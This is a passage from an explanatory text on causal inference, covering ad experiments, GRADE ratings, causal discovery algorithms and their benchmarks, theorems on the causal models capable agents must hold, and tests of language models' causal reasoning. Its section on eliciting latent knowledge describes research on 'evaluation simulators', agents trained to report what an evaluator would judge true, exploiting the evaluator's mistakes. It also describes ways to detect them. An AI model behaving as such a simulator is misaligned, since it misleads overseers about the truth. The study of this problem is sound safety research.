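The better method still overstated the effect on purchases almost fivefold. Each time a page loads, Facebook runs an auction to show advertisements to people it expects to respond. It does not keep most of the auction data, so the analysts could not adjust for it. They consider this a problem of data more than of models. The estimates were better when a campaign sought new customers than when it pursued people who had already visited the advertiser. One of the three analysts worked for Facebook's parent company and the other two were part-time employees, though the result reflects poorly on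 the platform's measurement tools.

Companies can also use past experiments to predict the effects of other campaigns. *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (2023) used 2,226 experiments to learn how a campaign's features predict its measured effect. In campaigns not used to fit the model, the predictions explained 88% of the variation in effects per dollar, compared with 19% for the industry's usual method of crediting the last advertisement clicked. The method requires a large stock of experiments on similar campaigns, which few fields have.

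### What predicts agreement

An observational study and a trial are most likely to agree when both compare the same treatments in similar people from the moment treatment starts, and when the observational analyst has measured whatever determined who was treated. Comparing two drugs that doctors prescribe to similar patients helps with the last condition, because people who take one drug are more like people who take the other than like people who take neither.

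Placebo tests give useful but imperfect warnings. RCT-DUPLICATE checked 35 outcomes for which the team already knew what to expect, and 83% came out as expected. Of the six emulations with an unexpected result on these outcomes, five still agreed strongly with their trials.

### Rating certainty with GRADE

Guideline panels must judge observational evidence before anyone knows whether a trial will confirm it. Many use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which an international group of researchers began to develop in 2000. Panels rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies starts at low by default. Panels lower the rating for bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, signs of unpublished studies, or indirectness (evidence about different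 people, treatments or outcomes from those in question). They can raise it for a large effect, a dose-response gradient, or confounding that would have hidden the effect. A relative risk above 2 or below 0.5 can raise the rating by one level, and a relative risk above 5 or below 0.2 can raise it by two.

The rules would have worked well for hormone therapy. The evidence that it protects the heart would have stayed at low certainty, because a relative risk of 0.66 is not a large enough effect to raise the rating. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer could rise from low to high certainty based only on the size of the effect. The evoke trials could count as high-certainty evidence about slowing early Alzheimer's disease, but their evidence about preventing it would be less certain because it is indirect.

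Critics object that the starting levels are crude. By default, the Welsh vaccine study starts at the same level as a simple comparison of vaccinated and unvaccinated people, though it deals with confounding far better. Nutrition researchers complain that long trials of diet are rarely feasible, so almost everything they find is rated low. Since 2019, GRADE has allowed observational studies to start with a high rating if the panel assesses them with ROBINS-I, a checklist that compares each study with a target trial. The panel usually still lowers the rating because of unmeasured confounding, but it now has to explain why.

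Philosophers who want evidence of mechanisms to count say that GRADE gives it no clear place. Mathew Mercuri and Amiram Gafni argue that its developers have never justified their choice of factors or the way they combine them. Ratings also depend on judgement, and two panels can grade the same studies differently. In 2016 Gerald Gartlehner and colleagues tested whether the grades predicted which estimates would remain stable as new studies appeared, and found that they were poor predictors. That is a serious weakness in a measure of certainty, but a panel that uses GRADE must record its reasons, so readers can see where they disagree with the panel.

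## Algorithms that infer causal networks from data

Causal discovery means inferring a whole causal graph from data, and researchers have been writing algorithms for it since about 1990. A guideline panel asks about one cause and one effect at a time, but a biologist who has measured thousands of genes may want to know which of them affect which others, across millions of pairs.

### The PC algorithm by hand

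The best-known of these algorithms, PC, is named after the first initials of its inventors, Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) illustrates it with four variables, which we can imagine as survey answers about exposure to pollen, infection with a cold virus, sneezing, and the number of tissues used. In this example, pollen and the virus both cause sneezing, and sneezing leads people to use tissues. The algorithm receives only the table of answers.

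1. Draw a line between every pair of variables. Here that makes six lines.
2. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent. Pollen and the virus are independent, so five lines remain.
3. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent once a neighbour of either is held constant. Among people who sneeze equally often, neither pollen nor the virus helps to predict tissue use, so the lines from pollen to tissues and from the virus to tissues go. Three lines remain, all of which meet at sneezing.
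4. Repeat with two neighbours held constant, then three, until there are too few neighbours to continue. No more lines disappear in this example.
5. Look for pairs of unconnected variables that share a neighbour. If the pair became independent without holding that neighbour constant, the neighbour is a collider. Pollen and the virus were independent from the start, so the arrows are pollen → sneezing ← virus.
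6. Propagate the arrows. If the last line pointed from tissues to sneezing, sneezing would be a collider between pollen and tissues. But pollen and tissues became independent only when sneezing was held constant, so the arrow must be sneezing → tissues.

This is the true graph, and the only one of the 543 possible graphs of four variables that implies exactly these independences. PC can't always find the direction of every line. In the survey of sleep, stress and headaches, where stress was not a collider, it would find both lines but could not direct either.

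Spirtes, Glymour and Richard Scheines proved that PC returns exactly the Markov equivalence class of the true graph if there are no hidden common causes, faithfulness holds and every judgement about independence is correct. In practice those judgements come from statistical tests on limited data, and wrongly deleting one line changes which tests the algorithm runs next. Colombo and Maathuis (2012), in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, ran PC on the activity of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples, shuffling the order of the genes 25 times. Each run found about 5,000 lines. About 1,500 appeared whatever the order, but about 2,000 appeared in no more than half of the runs. When Colombo and Maathuis compared the predicted effects with experiments that had disabled individual genes, the predictions from some orders were much better than chance and those from others were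 no better.

The order of the columns in a table has nothing to do with yeast biology, so the PC algorithm's dependence on it is a serious defect. Colombo and Maathuis largely fixed this by updating the list of neighbours only at the end of each round of tests. Researchers still build on the algorithm. *Reusable Conditional Resampling via Flow Matching for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) keeps PC's basic steps but tests for independence with a generative neural network.

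PC can help researchers choose which experiments to run even when the network it finds is unreliable. In a study that Glymour and colleagues describe, researchers wanted to know which of 21,326 genes affect when the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* flowers, and had only 47 samples. They ran PC on 100 random halves of the data and ranked the genes by how consistently they appeared to have a large effect. Five of the top 25 were already known to affect flowering. The researchers could test nine of the others in mutant plants, and found that four of them also affected flowering.

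### What other methods assume

PC assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which is often unrealistic. The Fast Causal Inference algorithm (FCI) does not make this assumption, and can sometimes show that a hidden cause exists. Suppose another survey records pollen, sneezing, fever and recent vaccination, but not the virus, which causes both sneezing and fever. Vaccination can also cause a fever. Sneezing and fever are correlated, but sneezing can't be causing fever, because pollen would then be correlated with fever, and it isn't. Fever can't be causing sneezing either, since vaccination is not correlated with sneezing. Something unrecorded must therefore cause both. FCI still cannot determine whether pollen causes sneezing or only shares a hidden cause with it, and no method that relies only on independences could.

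Score-based methods compare whole graphs instead of testing one independence at a time. Greedy Equivalence Search (GES) starts with no arrows, adds whichever arrow most improves a score until none helps, and then removes arrows in the same way. A common score is

log-likelihood − (k/2) × log n,

where k is the number of parameters in the model and n the number of observations. The second term penalises complexity. With 1,000 observations, an arrow that needs one extra parameter must raise the log-likelihood by more than about 3.5 to stay in the graph. With unlimited data, GES finds the same equivalence class as PC under nearly the same assumptions.

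LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) can choose between equivalent graphs by using the shape of the noise distribution. Let a cause X and noise E each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let Y = X + E. If we predict Y from X, the error is E, which is independent of X. If we predict X from Y, the best straight line is Y/2, and the error is X − Y/2. This error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0. Its size depends on Y, so a linear model with independent noise fits only from X to Y.

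If X and E were normally distributed, the errors would be independent of the predictor in both directions, and we could not tell from the data which variable was the cause. Shohei Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that data from a linear model determine the whole graph if there are no hidden common causes and at most one noise term is normal. Later work extended this to most nonlinear effects with additive noise. In practice, noise made up of many small influences tends to be nearly normal, and the closer it is to normal, the more data the method needs.

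Other methods use data from more than one setting. GIES extends GES to data from interventions. For example, if silencing gene A changes gene B, then A affects B and not the other way round. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters, Peter Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen introduced in 2016, doesn't require knowing what changed between the settings. It assumes that a variable responds to its direct causes in the same way everywhere, as long as nobody interferes with the variable itself. Suppose that in the second year of the first survey, more people took a pill that prevents sneezing. The relation between sneezing and tissue use would stay the same, but pollen and the virus would no longer predict tissue use as well. The method tries every set of predictors, discards those whose relation to the outcome changes between settings, and keeps only the variables that appear in all the remaining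 sets, which in this example means sneezing.

| Method | Main assumptions | What it recovers with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| PC, GES | Faithfulness, no hidden common causes | The equivalence class |
| FCI | Faithfulness | A broader class that allows for hidden common causes |
| LiNGAM | Linear effects, non-normal noise, no hidden common causes | The whole graph |
| Invariant causal prediction | Same response to direct causes in every setting | Some or all of one variable's direct causes |

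### Eleven molecules in a cell

These guarantees hold only if the assumptions do, so researchers also test the algorithms on systems whose causal graph is known. For years the standard test was a data set that Karen Sachs and colleagues published in 2005. They measured 11 proteins and other signalling molecules in thousands of individual human immune cells, after treating some of the cells with chemicals that stimulate or block particular molecules. They inferred a network from the data and compared it with the one biologists had pieced together from earlier experiments.

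The two networks were similar, which encouraged researchers. But according to Glymour and colleagues, researchers who reanalysed the data with other methods generally recovered neither Sachs's network nor the biologists'. The FASK algorithm came very close to an extended version of the biologists' network but missed the well-established arrow from the protein Mek to the protein Erk. The extended version also includes connections on which published experiments conflict, so a mismatch may be the algorithm's error or the biologists'. Eleven molecules are also too few to rank methods that differ slightly.

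### Sorting by variance

Most developers tested their algorithms on data simulated from causal graphs they had chosen, so they knew the correct answer. In 2018, a method called NOTEARS turned the search for a graph into a smooth optimisation problem, like those solved to train neural networks, and it recovered simulated graphs remarkably well. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* that this was largely because the variance of variables in such simulations tends to increase from causes to effects, which reveals their causal order.

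In a simulated chain A → B → C, let each variable be 1.5 times the one before it plus noise with variance 1. The variances are then

Var(A) = 1

Var(B) = 1.5² × 1 + 1 = 3.25

Var(C) = 1.5² × 3.25 + 1 ≈ 8.3.

Each variable passes its variance on to the next, which adds more, so sorting the variables by variance can reveal their causal order. Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables this way, predicts each from those before it and drops the weak connections. On simulated graphs of 10 to 50 variables, with 1,000 observations each, it matched NOTEARS and its successor GOLEM. On average, more than 94% of the directed paths in these graphs ran from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance.

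In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. Measuring a length in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its variance by a million but does not change its causes. When Reisach and colleagues rescaled every simulated variable to have the same variance, NOTEARS did far worse. In Sachs's protein data, variance increased along 57% of paths, close to the 50% expected by chance. Rescaling does not affect PC because its independence tests do not depend on units.

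Some clues remain after rescaling. In the chain above, the correlation is 0.83 between A and B and 0.94 between B and C, whatever the units. An algorithm could guess the direction of the chain from this increase. The pattern arises because programmers draw the strength of every effect at random from the same range, and there is no reason to expect effects in genes or economies to be distributed this way.

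### Silencing hundreds of genes

Biologists can now use gene editing to silence hundreds of genes, one per cell, and measure how all the others respond. *CausalBench* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2022) uses two such experiments to test causal discovery algorithms.

| Cell line | Cells | Cells with no gene silenced | Genes silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562 (leukaemia) | 162,751 | 10,691 | 622 |
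| RPE1 (retina) | 162,733 | 11,485 | 383 |

Nobody knows the true network in these cells, so CausalBench compares each inferred network with databases of known interactions and also tests it on a fifth of the cells, which the algorithms never see. The test checks whether silencing the gene at the start of an arrow changes the activity of the gene at its end, and how often the network omits a real effect.

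In *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data*, Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues (2025) found that GIES, which uses interventions, did no better than GES, which ignores them, although in theory interventions should help a great deal. PC, NOTEARS and several others seemed to extract very little information from the data. Part of the reason is that many of the algorithms could not handle all the genes at once, so the researchers ran them on small groups of genes. A gene outside the group can then become a hidden common cause, which most of these methods assume does not exist. Genes also regulate one another in loops, which a causal graph does not allow.

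*The CausalBench Challenge* (Chevalley, 2025) reports on a competition to improve on these results, which the winning entries did by a wide margin. Mean Difference, one of the best and simplest entries, draws an arrow from A to B if silencing A changes the average activity of B. It did well partly because the statistical score measures almost the same thing. If A affects B only through C, Mean Difference still draws an arrow from A to B, and the score counts it as correct. That arrow is a mistake for someone who wants the network, but someone looking for a drug target may need to know only the total effect of A.

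### A tunnel of light and a tunnel of wind

*The Causal Chambers* (Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann, 2024) describes two computer-controlled boxes built to test algorithms on real data for which the correct causal graph is known. The light tunnel contains a coloured lamp, two rotating polarising filters and several light sensors, and the computer can set 32 of its 41 variables. The wind tunnel contains two fans, a hatch and several barometers, and the computer can set 21 of its 32 variables. The physics is familiar, and the researchers confirmed the arrows in each causal graph with randomised experiments.

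On the light tunnel, GES and a method for interventions with unknown targets both found the strong, roughly linear effects of the lamp's colours on the sensors. They did poorly with the filters, whose effect on brightness follows a curve, and with small extra lights that matter only when the main light is dim. This is unsurprising, because both methods assumed linear effects. On the wind tunnel, PCMCI+, an algorithm for measurements over time, did about as well as random guessing, although it was designed for this kind of data.

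A test of invariance gave better results. Gamella and colleagues predicted the reading of one light sensor, then changed some of the tunnel's settings. A model that used only the sensor's causes, the three colours of the lamp, had the most stable errors. Models with additional variables were more accurate under the original settings but less accurate when a change affected those variables. However, the researchers supplied the causes from their knowledge of the tunnel.

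A missing arrow in the tunnels' graphs means only that nobody has detected an effect, so a few of the algorithms' apparent mistakes could be real but weak effects. Those few could not explain why the algorithms performed close to guessing. Gamella and colleagues also caution that success in such simple systems would not guarantee success in a cell or a climate.

### Pretrained networks and language models

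One can also train a neural network to infer the causal graph from data, instead of designing a search procedure. AVICI is a network trained on data simulated from large numbers of random causal models to predict the graph behind each dataset. Given a new table of data, it estimates the probability of every possible arrow in one pass.

In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (November 2026), Sprengel and Velten tested AVICI and five other methods. The table gives scores for the five methods they ran on simulated networks of ten genes. The score combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found, giving more weight to the first. A perfect score is 1.

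| Method | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AVICI | Network pretrained on simulated causal models | 0.92 |
| DCDI | Neural causal model fitted to each data set | 0.90 |
| Mean Difference | Average change when a gene is silenced | 0.80 |
| GIES | Score-based search with interventions | 0.76 |
| GRNBoost2 | Predicts each gene from the others, ignoring interventions | 0.53 |

Each score is an average over only five data sets, so chance could explain the differences among the top four. The ranking also depended on clean data. In networks of 40 genes with simulated measurement errors like those of real experiments, AVICI and DCDI lost much of their accuracy, and Mean Difference did best.

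Sprengel and Velten then used real melanoma cells in which biologists had disabled 221 genes. Across all 221, no two methods shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows, and many scored close to random guessing. Two networks that differ this much cannot both be close to the truth. Sprengel and Velten suggest that AVICI's main problem is that real cells differ from its training data. This is similar to the problem with NOTEARS, since a neural network trained on simulations can learn whatever regularities the simulator produces.

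Language models can add background knowledge about the variables, learned from text. In *Causal-Copilot* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a language model examines a data set, then selects and runs one of more than 20 algorithms. The system repeats the analysis on random resamples of the data to see how often each arrow appears, keeping the arrows that appear consistently and dropping those that rarely do. The language model reviews only the arrows for which the resampling results are unclear, and may remove or reverse an implausible arrow or restore a plausible one that the statistics had rejected.

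Wang and colleagues report that the system outperformed standard methods. It used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which newer models have since surpassed. A language model can supply the fact that age is never an effect of income, and so direct an arrow that no independence test could. But this knowledge comes from published work, so it helps most with familiar variables and least with discoveries. It also complicates testing, because a language model's training data may include the accepted answer to a well-known benchmark such as the Sachs network.

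### Finding the variables

Every method described so far starts from a table whose columns someone has already defined. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, point out that most research on causality starts this way, and that choosing the variables takes a great deal of knowledge. The cholesterol trials show why this choice matters, since HDL particles may protect the arteries even though the amount of cholesterol in them does not.

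Schölkopf and colleagues use the term "causal representation learning" for the task of finding causal variables in raw data. A single pixel from a robot's camera, for example, is a poor candidate for a cause because it can show a different object when the camera moves. A program that reads doctors' notes has to identify "winded on the stairs" and "dyspnoea on exertion" as values of the same variable.

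Observation alone is not enough to identify the causal factors behind a set of images. Suppose two independent factors, A and B, determine every image, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Then (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2 are also independent, have the same distributions and determine the images equally well, so no number of images can show which pair is real. Experiments can, if each changes only one real factor. An experiment that shifts A alone changes both (A + B)/√2 and (A − B)/√2, so these cannot be the real factors.

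Simon Buchholz and colleagues proved a theorem based on this idea in 2023. They assume that the factors affect one another linearly with normally distributed noise, that different values of the factors always produce different images, and that the data include an experiment on each factor. The images may depend on the factors in complicated, nonlinear ways. Under these assumptions, the factors and the causal graph among them can be recovered from the data, except for the factors' names and units.

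In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested the method in the light tunnel. Five factors determined each photograph: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. The researchers set these factors according to a causal graph they chose. They gave the algorithm 10,000 photographs taken without an intervention and another 10,000 for each factor, taken with an intervention on that factor. They repeated the test with simulated photographs that look almost the same but contain no noise.

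| | Real photographs | Simulated photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between true and recovered factors | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Corrections needed to the causal graph | 7.6 | 2.0 |

On the real photographs, the algorithm returned a very different graph each time it ran. The photographs did contain the necessary information, since an ordinary neural network trained on labelled examples recovered all five factors. Gamella and colleagues think the likely cause is noise from the flickering lamp and the camera's sensor, which the algorithm assumes is absent.

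They also tested a method that compares several "views" of the same scene, such as a photograph and a set of sensor readings, to find the factors they share. It could not separate the angles of the two filters, even though one of the views contained a sensor reading that followed the second filter's angle almost perfectly. None of the three methods recovered the factors consistently from the real data, and most also failed on the simulated data.

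## Proofs about the causal knowledge a capable agent must have

The light-tunnel algorithms tried to recover a causal graph from photographs. One can also recover a graph by watching the choices of an agent (a person or program that acts to achieve a goal), if the agent keeps choosing well when the system around it changes. Several theorems since 2024 use this fact to show what a capable agent must have learned, whatever its design or training.

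### A switch between two treatments

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the method with an agent that chooses between two treatments. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program in a simulated clinic treats patients whose fever comes from either a virus or a bacterium. An antiviral cures every viral infection, an antibiotic cures every bacterial one, and neither drug helps with the other kind. The program scores 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. We tell it about every change we make to the clinic, but it never reports a probability.

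First we announce that no patient has had the vaccine against the virus. The program prescribes the antiviral, so a virus must be the likelier cause, but we don't know by how much. To find out, we mix in a second intervention. With probability q we leave the unvaccinated patient alone, and otherwise we give the patient a bacterial infection instead. If p is the probability that an unvaccinated patient has a virus, the antiviral now cures a share pq of patients and the antibiotic cures 1 − pq. The two are equally good when

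q = 1/(2p).

As we lower q from 1, the program switches to the antibiotic at q = 0.625, so p is 0.8. Then we announce that everyone has had the vaccine, and mix in viral infections. This time the program starts with the antibiotic and switches at q = 0.714, so 70% of vaccinated patients have a bacterial infection and 30% a viral one. Setting vaccination from outside changed the probability of a viral infection from 80% to 30%, so we can tell from the program's prescriptions alone that vaccination affects which infection people have.

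### The theorem

The calculation assumed that the program always prescribes the better treatment. Its regret measures how far it falls short of that:

regret = expected score of the best policy − expected score of the agent's policy,

where a policy is a rule for choosing actions from the available information. If the regret is at most 0.05, the program may prescribe the worse treatment when the cure rates differ by no more than 5 percentage points. It could then switch anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, and we could conclude only that p lies between 0.76 and 0.84. If the vaccine reduced the probability of a virus only from 80% to 78%, we would probably miss its effect.

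Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that this works in general. Let σ be an intervention, π_σ the agent's policy once it knows about σ, and π*_σ the best policy under σ. Suppose that for every σ in a large set,

E[U | π_σ] ≥ E[U | π*_σ] − δ,

where U is the score, or utility. Then the agent's policies determine an approximate causal model, with probabilities P′ that satisfy

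|P′(v | direct causes of V) − P(v | direct causes of V)| ≤ γ(δ)

for every variable V that influences the score, directly or indirectly. The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. With zero regret, the policies determine the graph and all its probabilities exactly. With some regret, the recovered graph may lack a few weak arrows.

The set of interventions must include every way of replacing a variable's value with a function of that value, such as fixing it, shifting it or reversing it, and every random mixture of these. It must also include hiding information from the agent. The proof has four further conditions:

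- The agent's decision does not change any other variable that affects the score. A diagnosis meets this condition, but steering a car does not.
- No single decision is best in every situation, because an agent could then do well without learning anything.
- Whoever reads the model from the agent's choices knows how the agent scores outcomes.
- The environment is not one of a set of exceptions with probability zero. In one exception, a variable changes only how widely another one varies, while the score depends only on the average.

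Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an agent with an approximately correct causal model has enough information to achieve low regret.

The theorem partly assumes what it proves, since no agent could respond well to every intervention without knowing something about the effects. But it assumes good responses only in a single decision, and it concludes that the agent must know the causal relations among all the variables that affect the score, including some that the agent never observes.

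The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Suppose a program learns to diagnose a disease from records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. The disease causes the symptoms, but an arrow from symptoms to disease would fit the records equally well. If a program had low regret under every intervention, the arrow's direction could be inferred from its decisions, so no training method can reliably produce such a program from these records without further assumptions. Data on symptoms in a place where the disease is more common could help, because a change in how common a cause is usually changes how common its effects are.

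### When actions change the world

Most agents change their surroundings, which the original theorem did not allow. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the theorem to such agents, and to tasks in which an agent makes a sequence of decisions and sees only part of the situation. In one example, a program controls a sprinkler. It knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and it scores points for wet grass but loses some for using water. Its decision affects the score partly by changing whether the grass is wet.

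The extension requires more prior knowledge. In *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, an earlier version of the work, Ceriscioli and Mohan assume that we already know the arrows immediately around the decision and the probabilities of its direct effects. In the sprinkler example, we must already know how watering and rain affect the grass. We can then infer the rest from the agent's choices, such as how the chance of rain depends on the month.

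### Many goals in one world

An agent can also be versatile by pursuing many different goals in an unchanging world. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that see the full state of their environment and can eventually get from any state to any other. It proves that if such an agent can achieve goals made up of many steps, its policy determines the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′.

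The proof again uses the point where the agent's choice switches. For example, a warehouse robot's wheels might slip, so that driving forward takes it to the next square only 30% of the time. We ask it to try 100 times and to commit beforehand to succeeding either at most k times or more than k times. The robot does best to choose "more than k" when k is 29 or lower and "at most k" when k is 30 or higher, so we can infer the probability from the switch at 30 out of 100.

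If goals can have up to n steps, and the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, the error in a recovered probability P is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.3 and n = 101, this bound is 0.065 for a perfect agent and 0.092 for one that succeeds half as often as it could. The bound is also 0.065 for an agent that achieves only 1% of the possible success rate on goals of 10,001 steps. For rare events, the error can be larger relative to the probability. If an event has a probability of 0.001, a perfect agent with n = 101 could be wrong by 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so a competent robot may know very little about rare accidents. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities.

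They tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as the agents mastered longer goals.

Such a model may not determine the direction of causation. Suppose a program controls a pump attached to a sealed chamber, and the state consists of the air pressure and the position of a gauge's needle, recorded at the same moment. The program can learn the exact probability of each combination after each action of the pump, and plan perfectly with that knowledge. But those probabilities are consistent with both a graph in which the pressure moves the needle and one in which the needle changes the pressure. The difference matters only if somebody jams the needle, which the program cannot do. As Richens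 and colleagues point out, adapting to changes in the environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

### What an agent must remember

These results assume good performance on every goal or under every intervention. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only good performance on average, and allows agents that choose partly at random. Suppose an agent must pick one of two bets, which succeed 80% and 20% of the time. If it picks the worse bet with probability w, its success rate is 0.8 − 0.6w, which is lower than the best possible rate of 0.8 by a fraction 0.75w of that rate. An agent whose shortfall is at most 3% can therefore pick the worse bet at most 4% of the time, so an observer can infer from its choices which bet is better.

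Nayebi also proved that knowing perfectly what each action does is not, in general, enough to determine counterfactuals. An agent could know the exact recovery rates with and without aspirin and still not know whether Ruth would have recovered if she hadn't taken it.

An agent that cannot see everything relevant to its choice has to remember some of it. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are not told which environment they are in. For example, a delivery robot might reach a junction where it should turn left on icy days and right on dry ones, although the junction looks the same on both. It can tell the days apart only by remembering whether it slipped earlier. If a wrong turn loses 10 points and the robot loses at most 1 point on average on either kind of day, it must turn left at least 90% of the time on icy days and at most 10%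 on dry ones, a gap of at least 80 percentage points. Since its choice depends on the weather only through its memory, the distribution of its memory contents must differ between icy and dry days by at least as much.

This shows that the memory distinguishes the two kinds of day, but not that the robot has learned how ice affects its wheels. Yamin and colleagues assumed a stronger condition. They proved that if an agent's memory contains enough information to predict how well each action would serve a wide range of test goals, one can work out the effects of those actions from the memory.

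### From the theorems to real systems

The theorems apply only to agents that are competent across a very wide range of changes, so they do not show that every impressive AI system contains a causal model of the world. Levine's example of an agent without this competence is a thermostat. It keeps a room warm when connected to a heater, but this is no evidence that it has a model of heating. If somebody connects it to an air conditioner instead, it responds to a cold room by making it colder.

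Richens and Everitt apply their theorem to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received an unfamiliar treatment. To choose well without trial and error, she must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms. This is convincing for the kinds of changes she can handle, but a doctor who does well in ten wards might do badly in an eleventh, and no finite series of tests can cover every intervention and mixture of interventions. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to have partial causal knowledge. Nayebi's results suggest the same limit, since an agent need not make distinctions that its tasks never test. Levine lists as an open problem the number of experiments needed to recover a model when each experiment shows only one action.

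The theorems also don't establish that the agent stores its model in a readable form or uses it to plan. A huge table listing the best prescription for every possible change to the clinic would satisfy the first theorem, and we could calculate the causal graph from it, even though the table lists no causes. To find out how a system represents its environment, researchers have to examine its internals. Kenneth Li and colleagues did this in 2022 with a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the network, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. This is good evidence that the network has an internal model, but Othello is a small world with fixed rules.

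The recovery method also depends on knowing the agent's goal. Suppose the clinic's program gives 1.5 times as much weight to curing a bacterial infection as to curing a viral one. It would then switch treatments at q = 0.75. An observer who assumed equal weights would calculate that 67% of unvaccinated patients had a virus instead of 80%. In general, behaviour alone cannot determine both what an agent believes and what it wants. The theorems also take the list of variables as given, although finding the right variables is itself a hard problem.

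### Asking the agent

If a capable system has learned something its developers don't know, the simplest way to find out would be to ask it, but it is difficult to train a system to report what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in 2021.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a truthful answer as one that is correct and an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken report gives an honest answer that is not truthful. A sufficiently capable agent with enough information always guesses right, so its honest and truthful answers are the same. Rewarding true answers might therefore seem a way to train honesty.

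However, developers can reward only the answers that they *judge* to be true. Suppose an engineer trains a program to say whether pieces of code are correct. The program might learn to report whether the code is correct, or to report what the engineer would conclude. Friedl and colleagues call an agent of the second kind an evaluation simulator, and they proved two results about it:

- If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator. For example, if she always overlooks errors in leap years, the program earns more by calling such code correct.
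- If she makes no mistakes during training but would make some on other code, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. The honest program and the simulator give the same answers throughout training and earn the same reward, so the feedback cannot favour either.

The second result holds for any training method that depends only on the agent's behaviour and does not favour any agent over an equally capable one. It is less surprising than the word "impossibility" suggests, since a method that cannot distinguish two agents cannot guarantee producing a particular one of them. The result also doesn't establish how often training would produce the simulator. Real training methods do favour some solutions, such as those that are simpler for a network to learn, but it is unclear whether this favours honesty. The theorem does not cover methods that examine a system's internal workings.

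Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent describe the world with the same variables, and they consider only questions about the values of variables, not about what causes what. Their reasoning seems to apply to causal questions too. A program trained on people's ratings of its explanations could learn to give the causes that raters find convincing. Its correct answers to questions the raters could check would not show that it was honest about the others.

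Comparing a program's statements with its actions would help only if we knew its goal, and training leaves the goal uncertain for the same reason. A more direct test uses cases that the evaluator would judge wrongly but the tester knows the truth about, such as code in which the tester has hidden an error that the engineer would miss. A program that can find the error but calls the code correct is probably reporting the engineer's opinion. If it points out the error, that is evidence of honesty, at least about errors of that kind.

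## Question-and-answer tests of language models

Language models learn to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text, much of which states what causes what. A model that correctly answers a question about causes may have worked out the answer, or it may be repeating a statement it was trained on. Since 2023, researchers have built question-and-answer tests to distinguish these two cases.

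### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argued that language models only repeat causal claims from their training text. Their example is that air gets colder with altitude. A researcher can discover this by measuring altitude and temperature in many places and running an algorithm such as LiNGAM, whereas a language model can pick it up from Wikipedia. Text contains the conclusions people have drawn from experiments, so a model can learn causal facts from patterns in words, even though the causal hierarchy theorem shows that observations alone do not in general determine the effects of interventions. A model will learn false claims in the same way, which would explain why its answers are sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

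Zečević and colleagues suggest that learning from measurements amounts to understanding but learning from an article does not. That seems too strict, because most people who know that smoking causes lung cancer have only read or heard it. A fairer test is whether a model can use causal information to answer a question that nobody has answered before.

Early results were mixed. Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT models beat earlier methods on counterfactual questions. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) cautions that these questions were simple, typically stating one event and asking what would have happened without it. Also in 2023, Zhijing Jin and colleagues published *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, which introduced a set of more than 200,000 items that each describe some correlations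 and propose a causal conclusion. The model must say whether the conclusion follows, as in the survey of sleep, stress and headaches. Several models did poorly. Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues then led five models through the PC algorithm one step at a time in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (2024), and all five improved. A wrong answer to a single question may therefore mean only that the model did not go through the necessary steps.

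### Questions from a hidden causal model

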